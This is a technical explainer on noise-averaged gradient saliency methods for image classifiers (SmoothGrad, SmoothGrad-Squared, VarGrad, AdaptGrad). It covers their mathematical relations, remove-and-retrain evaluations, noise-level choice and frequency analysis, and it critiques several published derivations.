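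Agarwal and colleagues tested the equivalence on simulated points in two dimensions, 10,503 records of Polish companies with 15 features, and 12,330 online shopping sessions with 11 features. The classifiers were small networks with ten units per hidden layer. At $\sigma = 1$, the two explanations agreed closely after about 100 perturbations on all three datasets, far fewer than the bounds suggest. With less noise, they agreed after fewer perturbations, although the C-LIME bound grows as $\sigma$ approaches zero. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that this mismatch comes from their worst-case analysis. The experiments confirm the theorem, but the figure of 100 does not carry over to images, which have far more than 15 features.

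### What Smilkov and colleagues saw in 2017

The original evidence for SmoothGrad is visual. Smilkov and colleagues applied it to Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet photographs, and to a small network for handwritten digits. They inspected a random sample of 200 images to see whether the highlights fell on the object rather than the background. They found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than those from the plain gradient and from Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a straight path from a reference image to the input. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values at each ReLU during the backward pass, gave the sharpest maps but often failed, especially on images with a uniform background. SmoothGrad helped most when a uniform background surrounded the object.

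They also looked at images with two recognisable objects, such as a cat and a dog. For each image they computed one map per class, scaled both to run from 0 to 1 and subtracted one from the other. In the examples they show, SmoothGrad separated the two objects better than the other methods did. Averaging Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation maps over noisy copies of the image also made them look better.

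These observations establish that the maps look cleaner, and almost everyone who has tried the method since has confirmed this, but they are weak evidence that the maps explain the network better. The researchers judged their own method without a scoring scheme, and their criterion has the same weakness as an object mask. They also mention that the maps might look cleaner because noise acts differently on different textures, which could explain the effect of uniform backgrounds.

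One of their experiments is relevant to the cause of the grain: training a network on noisy images also made its plain gradient maps cleaner, and combining noisy training with SmoothGrad gave the cleanest maps. But noisy training produces a different network, so its cleaner gradient maps cannot validate a map of the original one.

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" reports little further change in the maps beyond 50 samples, which is why 50 is the usual default. This is weaker evidence of convergence than it seems, because sampling error falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The first 50 samples reduce it to 14 per cent of the standard deviation of a single gradient, and the next 50 reduce it only to 10 per cent. A viewer would hardly notice that second reduction even if much of the remaining grain were sampling error. Taking absolute values after averaging also stops positive and negative errors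 in nearby pixels from cancelling visually. A pixel whose exact average is zero, with gradients of standard deviation $v$, has a typical brightness of $0.8v/\sqrt{n}$, which is $0.11v$ at 50 samples and $0.08v$ at 100.

In an example from Zhou and colleagues, which used VGG16 and one photograph of a dog with noise at 20 per cent of the range, the map settled at around 50 to 70 samples. At 100 samples it still had specks along the dog's outline and an unclear face. They attribute this to noisy pixels that fall outside the valid range. But they define this "inherent noise" as the share of such pixels, so measuring it does not show that those pixels cause the specks. The specks could also come from sampling error, or they could be part of the exact average, as they would be for a linear classifier with speckled weights. A second run with fresh noise would help to distinguish these explanations,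 because only specks from sampling error would move.

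## Taking the mean, the mean square or the variance

SmoothGrad averages the gradients at the noisy copies. SmoothGrad-Squared squares every derivative before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the derivatives at each pixel. All three use the same gradients and take about the same amount of computation, but they can rank the pixels very differently.

### How the three maps are related

Let $g$ be the derivative at one pixel in a random noisy copy, and $\mu$ its mean. Writing $g$ as $\mu + (g - \mu)$ and squaring gives

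$$\mathbb{E}[g^2] = \mu^2 + 2\mu\,\mathbb{E}[g - \mu] + \mathbb{E}[(g-\mu)^2] = \mu^2 + \mathrm{Var}(g)$$

because $g - \mu$ averages to zero. A SmoothGrad-Squared map is therefore the squared SmoothGrad map plus the VarGrad map. The identity also holds exactly for a finite sample, provided that the variance divides by $n$. For example, if the derivatives at a pixel are −1, 2 and 5, the mean is 2, the mean square is 10 and the variance is 6.

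SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad give nearly the same map wherever the squared mean $\mu^2$ is small compared with the variance. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues report that this seems to be the case for many images (*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, 2018).

The name SmoothGrad-Squared has two meanings. Hooker and colleagues use it for the mean square, which they describe as an unpublished variant that was the default in the open-source SmoothGrad code. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) uses it for the square of the averaged map, which would be 4 instead of 10 in the example above. This second version ranks pixels exactly as the absolute value of SmoothGrad does.

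### A line and a wave

For a linear classifier $f(x) = w^\top x$, SmoothGrad returns the weights $w$, SmoothGrad-Squared returns the squared weights, and VarGrad returns zero for every pixel, even though the pixels fully determine the score.

The function $f(x) = \sin(kx)$ is the opposite case. Its derivative is $k\cos(kx)$, and Gaussian noise gives

$$\mathbb{E}[g] = k\cos(kx)\,e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[g^2] = \frac{k^2}{2}\left(1 + \cos(2kx)\,e^{-2k^2\sigma^2}\right)$$

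As $\sigma$ grows, the mean goes to zero and the mean square to $k^2/2$. The variance is the mean square minus the squared mean, so it also goes to $k^2/2$.

The combined function $f(a,b) = 2a + \sin(10b)$ shows what each summary misses. With $\sigma = 0.3$, the SmoothGrad map is (2, 0) to within 0.11, the SmoothGrad-Squared map is (4, 50) and the VarGrad map is (0, 50). The noise in $a$ changes the score with a standard deviation of 0.6 and the noise in $b$ with one of 0.7, so the two pixels matter about equally in this neighbourhood. But SmoothGrad gives $b$ a value near zero, and SmoothGrad-Squared gives it 12.5 times the value of $a$.

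This follows from a general pair of limits on how much Gaussian noise changes the score:

$$\sigma^2\sum_i \left(\mathbb{E}[g_i]\right)^2 \;\le\; \mathrm{Var}\left[f(x+\epsilon)\right] \;\le\; \sigma^2\sum_i \mathbb{E}[g_i^2]$$

The left side is the variance explained by the best-fitting linear function, and the slopes of that function are the exact SmoothGrad map. The right-hand inequality is the Gaussian Poincaré inequality. In the example, the three quantities are 0.36, 0.86 and 4.86. SmoothGrad captures only the linear part of the score's response across the neighbourhood. SmoothGrad-Squared measures how steep the score typically is in any direction, and fast ripples can make the score very steep without changing it much. The two bounds differ by $\sigma^2$ times the sum of the VarGrad map, so VarGrad measures how far the score departs from a linear function.

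### VarGrad and the second derivatives

Seo and colleagues reached a related conclusion with their Theorem 2, by which VarGrad contains no first-derivative term. The leading term shows why. Close to $x$, the derivative at pixel $i$ is approximately

$$g_i(x+\epsilon) \approx g_i(x) + \sum_j H_{ij}\,\epsilon_j, \qquad H_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 S_c}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}$$

The first term is the same for every noise draw, so it adds nothing to the variance. The noise values are independent and each has variance $\sigma^2$, which leaves

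$$\mathrm{Var}(g_i) \approx \sigma^2\sum_j H_{ij}^2$$

The sum runs over all pixels $j$, so a pixel can get a high VarGrad score because its effect depends on other pixels. For $f(a,b) = ab$, the gradient at (3, 0) is (0, 3), but VarGrad gives both pixels the score $\sigma^2$ at every image.

Seo and colleagues write that "VarGrad is independent of the gradient of the score function". This is true in the sense that adding a linear function $w^\top x$ to the score shifts the gradient map by $w$ everywhere and leaves the variance unchanged, which can be shown without a Taylor series. But their claim that VarGrad is not related to the saliency map is too strong, because doubling the score doubles every derivative and quadruples VarGrad.

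The full series in Theorem 2 is also incomplete, because it omits the covariances between different odd powers of the noise, such as $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon^3$. For $\sin(10x)$ at a peak, with $\sigma = 0.05$, the leading term is 25 but the true variance is 19.7. The later terms in the published series cannot lower the total, because they are all squares multiplied by non-negative factors. The missing covariances start at order $\sigma^4$, so including them would not change the leading term or introduce a first-derivative term.

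ReLU networks again violate the theorem's assumptions, and the leading term would predict a VarGrad map of zeros. The actual variance comes from the kinks, where units switch on or off. If a unit adds $J$ to a pixel's derivative when it is on, and noise leaves it on with probability $p$, it contributes $J^2p(1-p)$ to the variance. This contribution is largest when the image lies on the boundary between on and off. For the two-pixel network $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1) + 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$ at (0.61, 0.60) with $\sigma = 0.1$, SmoothGrad gives (3.04, −1.18) and SmoothGrad-Squared gives (13.3, 5.4). VarGrad gives both pixels 4.05 because each unit's weights on the two pixels have the same magnitude.

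### When signs cancel

Derivatives cancel in a signed average when brightening a pixel raises the score in some noisy copies and lowers it in others. A simple example is a pair of units that detects contrast between two pixels by computing $|a - b| = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$. If $a = b$ in the original image, noise makes $a$ brighter in half of the copies and $b$ brighter in the other half, so the derivative with respect to $a$ is 1 half of the time and −1 otherwise. SmoothGrad therefore returns zero for both pixels, even though the output depends only on them.

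Taking absolute values before averaging prevents this, and it gives the same map as taking them afterwards only if no derivative changes sign. In general

$$\left|\mathbb{E}[g]\right| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}|g| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[g^2]}$$

Squaring before averaging also prevents cancellation, but it gives extra weight to rare, very steep derivatives. Three pixels are enough for the methods to disagree about all of them:

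| Derivative over the noisy copies | Absolute value after averaging | Absolute value before averaging | Mean square | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| B: 3 in half, −3 in half | 0 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| C: 10 in a tenth, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 9 |

Pixel A scores highest in the first column, B in the second, and C under the mean square. B and C tie under VarGrad.

In their frequency analysis of explanation methods, Mehrpanah and colleagues point out another problem with signed averages. The average changes continuously with the noise level, so if it has opposite signs at two noise levels, it must be zero somewhere between them. For example, take $f(x) = -x + 0.02\sin(100x)$ at $x = 0$. The plain derivative is 1 and the average under wide noise is −1. At $\sigma = 0.012$ the average is almost exactly zero, while the mean square is still about 1.1. They conclude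 that squared gradients are safer unless the sign is needed. The argument is right about cancellation, but in this example the average of −1 under wide noise correctly describes the overall slope, and a squared map can't show that this slope is negative.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues compared the methods by measuring how much a classifier's accuracy falls when it loses the pixels that a map ranks highest. Removing those pixels from a trained network's test images is not enough, because the altered images also look different from the ones it was trained on. Replacing a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs reduced a trained network's accuracy from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent. A network trained from scratch on images altered in the same way reached 63.53 per cent, so most of the drop came from that difference in appearance.

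Their test, which they call ROAR, for "remove and retrain", therefore goes as follows:

1. Train a network and compute a map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of pixels with the average colour of the dataset.
3. Train new networks from random weights on the modified training images and measure their accuracy on the modified test images.

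A map counts as better when accuracy is lower. Hooker and colleagues used ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird photographs) and Food-101 (food photographs). They averaged over 15 noisy copies per map and trained five networks for each combination of method, dataset and removal level.

On unmodified images, the networks reached 66.65 per cent on Birdsnap and 84.54 per cent on Food-101. After removal and retraining, the accuracies in per cent were:

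| Ranking of the pixels | Birdsnap, 50% removed | Birdsnap, 90% removed | Food-101, 50% removed | Food-101, 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 51.1 | 38.1 | 75.8 | 68.4 |
| Plain gradient | 58.3 | 56.1 | 83.1 | 78.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 65.3 | 65.0 | 84.0 | 83.1 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 33.0 | 12.4 | 64.8 | 8.3 |
| VarGrad | 33.2 | 9.2 | 67.4 | 15.7 |

Removing pixels in the order ranked by the plain gradient reduced accuracy less than removing them at random, and SmoothGrad's ranking reduced it even less. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad reduced it by far the most. On ImageNet with 90 per cent of pixels removed, accuracy was 63.5 per cent for the random ranking, 66.8 for the plain gradient, 11.1 for SmoothGrad-Squared and 10.4 for VarGrad. These differences are much too large to be due to chance.

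SmoothGrad failed with some base explanations but clearly improved on the single map for Guided Backpropagation. On Birdsnap, it lowered the accuracy at 90 per cent removal from 59.8 to 47.7 per cent, which is still worse than random. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values, so its maps may have fewer opposing signs to cancel.

Signs also affect the comparison. Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by signed value, so a pixel with a strongly negative derivative came last and stayed in the image. People who look at SmoothGrad maps usually look at absolute values. When Hooker and colleagues squared a single gradient, which ranks pixels by absolute value, it went from worse than random to slightly better than random. Squaring and averaging together produced a much larger gain, so the sign alone does not explain the success of SmoothGrad-Squared.

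Sampling error is another possible contributor. Suppose the derivatives at a pixel are normally distributed with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 1. With 15 samples, the sample mean has a standard error of 0.26, more than twice the true mean. The mean square has an expected value of 1.01 and a standard error of about 0.37. A SmoothGrad ranking of many such pixels would be mostly random, while the mean square would separate pixels with large derivatives from those with small ones.

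### The shape of the mask

Hooker and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, keeping the highest-ranked pixels and replacing the rest. On Birdsnap, a network given only SmoothGrad's top tenth of the pixels reached 64.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 55.3 per cent for SmoothGrad-Squared and 37.2 per cent for a random tenth. SmoothGrad was the best of these methods at finding pixels to keep, although it had been the worst at finding pixels to remove.

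The top and bottom tenths of SmoothGrad's ranking were almost equally useful, at 64.6 and 65.0 per cent, and both nearly matched the intact photographs. This may be partly because the ranking is signed, which puts strongly negative pixels in the bottom tenth. But the pattern of missing pixels could also reveal the class to the new network. A map is computed for a particular class, so its outline in the modified image can reveal the first network's answer. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019), which used the test on a smaller image collection, had already warned that the positions of missing pixels give the retrained network extra cues.

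Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) measured this leak in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. Using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they trained a network on only the masks, which are black-and-white images that mark the pixels a method would remove. With masks from SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients, the network reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for a network trained on the full photographs.

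They describe the leak with mutual information $I$, the amount that one variable reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the modified image. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x')$$

The left side limits the retrained network's accuracy. The test is meant to measure the first term on the right, the class information in the remaining pixel values. If every removed pixel has the same recognisable colour, the mask is visible in $x'$ and the last term is zero. All the class information in the mask then counts against the map, however well it selects pixels.

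To make the removed pixels hard to spot, Rong and colleagues replace each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, solving for all missing pixels together, and add a little noise. When a fixed colour filled the removed pixels, SmoothGrad on Integrated Gradients was the worst of four variants if the highest-ranked pixels were removed first and the best if the lowest-ranked were removed first. With the new filling, it was the best in both orders, ahead of the single map, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Across eight methods, the rank correlation between the results of the two orders rose from −0.01 to 0.61.

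The new filling also made retraining nearly unnecessary, because rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of at least 0.84. Rong and colleagues call the version without retraining ROAD, for "remove and debias". It took 33 seconds to evaluate one method, compared with 3,903 seconds with retraining.

These experiments weaken the case against SmoothGrad but do not show that it is the best summary. Even with the fixed colour, a single Integrated Gradients map beat SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad on CIFAR-10. This conflicts with what Hooker and colleagues found on larger images, so the filling cannot explain the whole difference. SmoothGrad-Squared was also among the best under ROAD when Guided Backpropagation was the base explanation.

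### What a drop in accuracy shows

A retrained network may rely on different features from the network whose map is being tested. Reviewers of the paper by Hooker and colleagues raise this objection in the reviews published by NeurIPS (2019). One reviewer imagines a classifier that identifies each digit from a mark in the corner of the image. A faithful map would highlight the corner. Once the corner is removed, a retrained network can learn to read the digit itself, so its accuracy hardly falls and the faithful map gets a bad score.

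Hooker and colleagues reply that a fall in accuracy makes it very likely that the removed pixels informed the original network. They add that testing several removal levels would reveal redundancy, because accuracy would drop sharply once all copies of the information were gone. They showed this on artificial data with 4 informative features out of 16. Under the worst possible ranking, accuracy stayed level until removal reached 75 per cent, when the informative features began to go. Without retraining, accuracy fell early, so the same ranking appeared to do well.

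This reply deals with redundancy better than with the question of which pixels the original network used. A drop in accuracy shows that the removed pixels carried information about the class, but the original network may have ignored that information. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) gives a small example in which an image has two pixels, each randomly 0 or 1, and the class is the value of the first. One method correctly reports which pixel a given network relies on, sometimes the first and sometimes the second. Another method always names the first pixel, whatever the network does. The second method gets the better removal score because removing the first pixel always destroys the class information, even though the method reveals nothing about the network.

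Another reviewer asked whether the test favours coarse maps. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tend to remove whole objects, while the other methods remove pixels scattered over the image. Song and colleagues tested this possibility and reported the results in a 2026 workshop version of their paper. They removed 90 per cent of each image at random in CUB-200, another collection of bird photographs. A retrained network reached 62 per cent accuracy when the removed pixels were scattered, but only 5 per cent when they formed a single rectangle. Neither mask depends on the network, yet the rectangle does as well on this test as VarGrad, which brought accuracy down to 9 per cent on Birdsnap, though the two datasets are not directly comparable.

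They then blurred the maps of several methods before ranking the pixels. Across three datasets, blurring improved the removal score in 76 of 81 comparisons. It did so in 78 of 81 under ROAD, which fills the removed pixels less visibly, so less visible filling does not solve this problem. Among the unblurred maps, the smoothness of the mask accounted for 82 to 95 per cent of the differences in accuracy, depending on the dataset and the removal level.

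Song and colleagues argue that blurring a map cannot add information about the network, so a better score after blurring is no evidence of a better explanation. The premise is correct but proves less than they suggest. Averaging the gradients of 50 noisy images cannot add information to those gradients either, yet the average may be a more useful ranking than any one of them. A blurred map might similarly be closer to how the network uses a region. The random rectangle is more convincing evidence, because its improvement cannot come from the network. It makes the large advantage of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad hard to interpret, since an unknown part of that advantage comes from removing pixels in compact patches.

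Researchers disagree about removal tests. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* still counts remove-and-retrain among the more defensible measures of faithfulness, because retraining controls for the unfamiliar look of damaged images. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) notes that even ROAD gives inconsistent results across models, datasets and training lengths. Some researchers now report several kinds of evidence together. For example, *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) combines ROAD with three measures of localisation, which don't remove any pixels.

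## The noise level and how local the explanation remains

A SmoothGrad map describes how the network behaves in a neighbourhood of the image, and the noise level $\sigma$ sets the size of that neighbourhood. The map stays grainy if there is too little noise, but too much makes it describe how the network treats pictures that no longer resemble the photograph. It is hard to tell from $\sigma$ alone how much noise is too much, because distances in 150,528 dimensions are unlike distances in a plane.

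### What "near the image" means

Take a 224 × 224 colour image with values between 0 and 1, and add noise with $\sigma = 0.15$. The squared length of the noise is a sum of 150,528 squared draws that average 0.0225 each, so the noisy copy lies at a distance of about

$$\sigma\sqrt{d} = 0.15 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 58.2$$

from the original. The distance varies between copies with a standard deviation of only $\sigma/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.11, so practically every copy is between 57.8 and 58.6 units away. The copies form a thin shell around the image, and none of them lies anywhere near its centre.

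Yet each copy moves very little in any particular direction. The displacement along a fixed direction $u$ of length 1 is $u \cdot \epsilon$, which has a standard deviation of 0.15, whether $u$ points along a single pixel value, the network's gradient or overall brightness. Brightening every pixel by 0.15 also moves the image by 58 units, but entirely along the brightness direction. The noise moves it by about 0.15 in that direction, which changes the mean pixel value by 0.0004.

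The relevant distance depends on how many directions the score responds to. A linear score with a gradient of length 1 typically changes by 0.15 under the noise, although a step of 58 units along the gradient would change it by 58. The effects of curvature, however, add up across directions. To second order, noise changes the average score by $\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i H_{ii}$, where $H_{ii}$ is the second derivative for input $i$. A second derivative of 0.001 in one direction adds about 0.00001 to the score, but the same value in all 150,528 directions adds 1.7. Averaging over more copies does not remove this effect, because every copy has the same noise level.

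The neighbourhood is therefore small for a feature that depends on one direction but large for anything that responds to graininess itself. For example, suppose a filter covers an 8 × 8 patch of a grey image, with weight 1/8 on each pixel in the left half and −1/8 on each in the right half. Its weights have length 1, so the noise in its output has a standard deviation of 0.15. An edge with a contrast of 0.1 between the halves gives an output of 0.4, well above the noise. A contrast of 0.02 gives 0.08, which is too small to stand out from the noise. At this noise level, SmoothGrad mostly explains how the network responds to strong edges and large shapes, even if the network also uses faint texture in the clean photograph.

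### Ten to twenty per cent

Smilkov and colleagues recommended a noise level of 10 to 20 per cent of the range between the lowest and highest pixel values. They chose it by comparing maps of a few photographs at several noise levels and judging which were clean but still showed the structure of the image. They did not tie the level to any measured property of the network, whereas Bykov and colleagues chose the level of weight noise that lowered accuracy by about 5 per cent.

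Later users have mostly stayed close to this range. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* uses SmoothGrad on training images to show which of their pixels influence the prediction for another image. It adds 10 per cent noise to 50 copies of each photograph, and 5 per cent to 30 copies of each of the much smaller CIFAR-10 images. It bases these settings on the 2017 advice and a grid of example maps with noise from 0 to 50 per cent. Zhou and colleagues take 20 per cent as the standard. So do Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026) in *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*, which applies the method to weather forecasts. Mehrpanah and colleagues use 10 per cent for their SmoothGrad baseline.

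Mehrpanah and colleagues point out that people who choose the noise level by eye tend to stop at the setting whose map shows what they expected to see. If a user expects the network to rely on the dog, the level that highlights the dog will seem right, so the map can no longer count as evidence that the network relies on the dog.

The same percentage can also mean different amounts of noise. If it is calculated from each image's own range, a 10 per cent rule adds noise of 0.04 to a hazy photograph with values between 0.3 and 0.7, but 0.1 to one with full contrast. Many networks also take rescaled pixels. Zhou and colleagues give the rescaled range for ImageNet as −2.12 to 2.64, so 20 per cent is 0.95, and noise of 0.2 added to the rescaled values is only about 4 per cent.

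The effect of noise also depends on image size. An object that fills 100 × 100 pixels of a large photograph fills about 14 × 14 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image. With $\sigma = 0.15$, the average brightness of a colour channel over the object varies by 0.0015 in the photograph and by 0.011 in the CIFAR-10 image. The same noise level therefore disturbs the large-scale content of the small image about seven times as much, which may be a reason to use less noise on small images.

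### What goes wrong at each end

At low noise levels, blurring largely preserves the slower fluctuations in the gradient. It halves the size of a fluctuation with a wavelength of $5.3\sigma$ and damps longer ones less. With 1 per cent noise, any fluctuation with a wavelength above about 0.05 keeps more than half its size. With 15 per cent noise, the wavelength has to be above 0.8, which is most of the pixel range.

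At high noise levels, the network may assign noisy copies to a different class than the clean image. SmoothGrad still differentiates the score of the original class $c$, even when another class scores higher. If the map uses log-probabilities and the network is almost certain that a noisy copy shows class $k$, the map for that copy is close to $\nabla z_c - \nabla z_k$. It then shows what separates the original class from class $k$, which may have been irrelevant to the clean image.

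Noise that changes the predicted class is a particular problem when the purpose is to explain a mistake. In *Where do Models go Wrong?*, Levin, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) score a network's filters instead of the pixels, by how strongly the loss on a misclassified image depends on each filter's weights. In one of their examples, a ResNet-50 classifies a great white shark as a killer whale. They also tried a SmoothGrad version, which averages the gradients with respect to the weights over noisy copies of the image, at noise levels of 1, 5, 10 and 50 per cent. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient contrasts the true class with whichever wrong class the network predicts. If heavy noise changed the prediction from killer whale to a third class, the average would highlight filters for a mistake that the network did not make on the original photograph. Anyone who uses high noise should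 therefore record the predicted class of every noisy copy.

Noise also pushes pixels outside the valid range. A pixel of value $v$ between 0 and 1 leaves the range with probability

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{v}{\sigma}\right) + \Phi\left(-\frac{1-v}{\sigma}\right)$$

Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.2$, measured as a fraction of the brightness range, pushes 1.2 per cent of mid-grey values and 50 per cent of pure black or white values outside that range. If brightness values are evenly spread, the expected share is about $0.8\sigma$, which gives 16 per cent at $\sigma = 0.2$ and 8 per cent at $\sigma = 0.1$. Zhou and colleagues measured 12.6 per cent on photographs, which is lower than the expected 16 per cent, presumably because photographs contain more mid-tones.

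A noisy copy can be unlike anything in the training data even if all its pixel values are valid. To find the noise level at which this becomes serious, Mehrpanah and colleagues tracked a ResNet-50's predictive entropy, which is highest when the network spreads its probability evenly over all classes. Entropy should keep rising as noise hides the picture. On ImageNet it rose and then fell, so the network became more confident again as the noise got heavier. On Food-101 it levelled off. They suggest that images this noisy are unlike the network's training data, and that larger input values produce larger logits, which softmax turns into confident probabilities.

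The maps also looked worse beyond this point, so Mehrpanah and colleagues treat it as an upper limit and express most noise levels as fractions of it. A level of 0.5 in their work means half that limit, not 50 per cent of the pixel range. The limit is a sensible safeguard, since it at least depends on the network. But a network can be wrong well before its entropy behaves strangely, so the limit caps the usable range but doesn't determine which level to use within it.

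### Noise that depends on the pixel

Zhou and colleagues propose AdaptGrad, which gives every pixel its own noise level so that few values leave the valid range. For pixel value $x_i$ and confidence level $c$ they set

$$\sigma_i = \frac{\min(x_i - x_{\min},\; x_{\max} - x_i)}{\sqrt{2}\,\operatorname{erf}^{-1}\left(\frac{1+c}{2}\right)}$$

where $\operatorname{erf}^{-1}$ is the inverse of the error function. The numerator is the distance to the nearer end of the range. At the recommended $c = 0.95$ the denominator is 2.24. With pixels between 0 and 1, a mid-grey pixel gets noise of 0.22, a pixel of value 0.1 gets 0.045, and a pure black or white pixel gets none. The formula is a little stricter than its description: at most 2.5 per cent of the draws leave the range, not 5. For evenly spread pixel values, Zhou and colleagues put the expected share outside the range at 1.4 per cent, compared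 with 16 per cent for SmoothGrad.

AdaptGrad's example maps look cleaner and show more detail, such as the face of a red fox. They were also sparser. On VGG16, the sparseness score was 0.542 for the plain gradient, 0.533 for SmoothGrad and 0.561 for AdaptGrad. On ResNet50, the scores were 0.563, 0.554 and 0.566. AdaptGrad was also sparser than SmoothGrad when each was combined with Integrated Gradients, with NoiseGrad, or with the product of gradient and image. Two checks on handwritten digits found nothing abnormal in either method.

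None of this measures faithfulness or localisation, and a sparser map can still highlight the wrong pixels. The comparison also changes both the amount of noise and its distribution over the pixels. For evenly spread pixel values, AdaptGrad's noise has a root mean square of about 0.13, and Zhou and colleagues compared it with SmoothGrad at 0.2, so some of the extra detail may come from using less noise. A comparison with SmoothGrad at 0.13 would separate the two effects.

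AdaptGrad also makes the map harder to interpret. SmoothGrad with a fixed $\sigma$ gives the gradient of one blurred score function for all images. Under AdaptGrad, the blur depends on the pixel values, so every image has its own blurred function, and two maps may differ because the images received different noise. The nearer end of the pixel range limits the noise in both directions, so dark and bright regions get a more local explanation than mid-tones within the same map. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this limit may also leave more of the original grain.

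### Each noise level favours a band of frequencies

Mehrpanah and colleagues explain the effect of the noise level in terms of frequencies. Here frequency means how rapidly the score varies as pixel values change, and not how fine the pattern looks in the picture. Write the score along one direction as a sum of waves:

$$f(x) = \sum_k a_k \sin(kx + \varphi_k)$$

Differentiation multiplies each wave by $k$, and averaging over Gaussian noise multiplies it by $e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}$. The exact SmoothGrad value is therefore

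$$\mathbb{E}[f'(x+\epsilon)] = \sum_k a_k\, k\, e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2} \cos(kx + \varphi_k)$$

A wave of amplitude 1 and angular frequency $k$ contributes at most $R(k) = k\,e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}$ to the smoothed gradient, where $\sigma$ is the noise level. Setting the derivative of $R$ to zero shows that this response peaks at $k = 1/\sigma$. At $\sigma = 0.15$, the peak is at $k = 6.7$, where the response is 4.0. The response is 0.66 at a tenth of that frequency and 0.22 at three times that frequency. Reducing the noise to 0.05 moves the peak to $k = 20$.

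The same result holds for a whole image. For a wave $\sin(k \cdot x)$ along some direction in pixel space, only the noise along that direction matters, so $k$ in the formula becomes the length of the wave vector. The band therefore depends on the 0.15 from the distance calculation, not on the 58.

Compared with the plain gradient, SmoothGrad is a low-pass filter, because the added noise damps only the fast waves. It is a band-pass filter only when compared with the score itself, because slow waves have shallow slopes and contribute little to the gradient even without noise. Essafouri and colleagues describe SmoothGrad as suppressing both high and low frequencies, which is true only in comparison with the score.

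SmoothGrad maps at two noise levels can rank the same pixels differently, even with infinitely many samples. For $f(a,b) = \sin(2a) + 0.5\sin(20b)$ at the point (0, 0), the plain gradient is (2, 10). SmoothGrad gives (1.99, 6.07) at $\sigma = 0.05$, so $b$ is still the more important pixel. At $\sigma = 0.15$ it gives (1.91, 0.11), and $a$ is much more important. The order changes at $\sigma = 0.09$, which is within the range that people use. Each map is correct for its own neighbourhood, so a user who publishes only one should say which neighbourhood it describes.

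Mehrpanah and colleagues show this kind of change in real maps of a ResNet-50, where some pixels had positive values at one noise level and negative values at another. They suggest measuring how much an image's maps differ between noise levels and treating a large difference as a warning sign. They computed this score for 1,000 ImageNet images by comparing each image's noise-free map with its maps at higher noise levels. The score showed no clear relation to predictive entropy, so users cannot infer from a confident prediction that the map will be consistent across noise levels.

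### The formula for squared gradients

Most of their analysis concerns SmoothGrad-Squared, for which they give a similar formula. With $k$ measured as above and $S_f(k)$ for the power of the score at frequency $k$, it reads

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f'(x+\epsilon)^2\right] \propto \int k^2\, S_f(k)\, e^{-2k^2\sigma^2}\, dk$$

This formula wrongly implies that noise removes fast waves from the squared map as well. For $f(x) = \sin(kx)$, the mean squared gradient tends to $k^2/2$ as the noise grows, whereas the formula gives a limit of zero. In the two-pixel example at $\sigma = 0.15$, the formula gives weights of 3.3 for $a$ and 0.0000015 for $b$. The true SmoothGrad-Squared values are 3.7 and 50, so $b$, which the formula almost eliminates, scores 14 times as high as $a$.

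The mistake is in a single step of Appendix A.3. The expected squared gradient is the total energy of a product, the gradient times the square root of the noise density $p$. The appendix replaces it with the total energy of the convolution of the same two functions. A product in the space of pixel values corresponds to a convolution of the spectra, so the correct version is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f'(x+\epsilon)^2\right] = \int \left|\left(\widehat{f'} * \widehat{\sqrt{p}}\right)(\omega)\right|^2 d\omega$$

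where the hats denote Fourier transforms, $*$ is convolution, and the origin is at the image. The noise smears the spectrum of the gradient over neighbouring frequencies. It does not multiply the spectrum by something that cuts off the high end.

Another, simpler problem with the published formula is that it would give the same squared map for every image. Moving from one image to another shifts the origin of the score function, which changes only the phases of the waves, and the power $S_f$ contains no phases. Mehrpanah and colleagues notice a version of this, call it counterintuitive, and attribute it to having placed the origin at the image. But placing the origin there cannot restore the phases missing from the power spectrum.

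Their damping factor $e^{-2k^2\sigma^2}$ does appear in the correct mean square for the sine wave, but it multiplies only the term that depends on the image's position on the wave. As the noise grows, the SmoothGrad-Squared value therefore depends less on whether the image is on a steep or a flat part, and it approaches the average squared slope of the whole wave.

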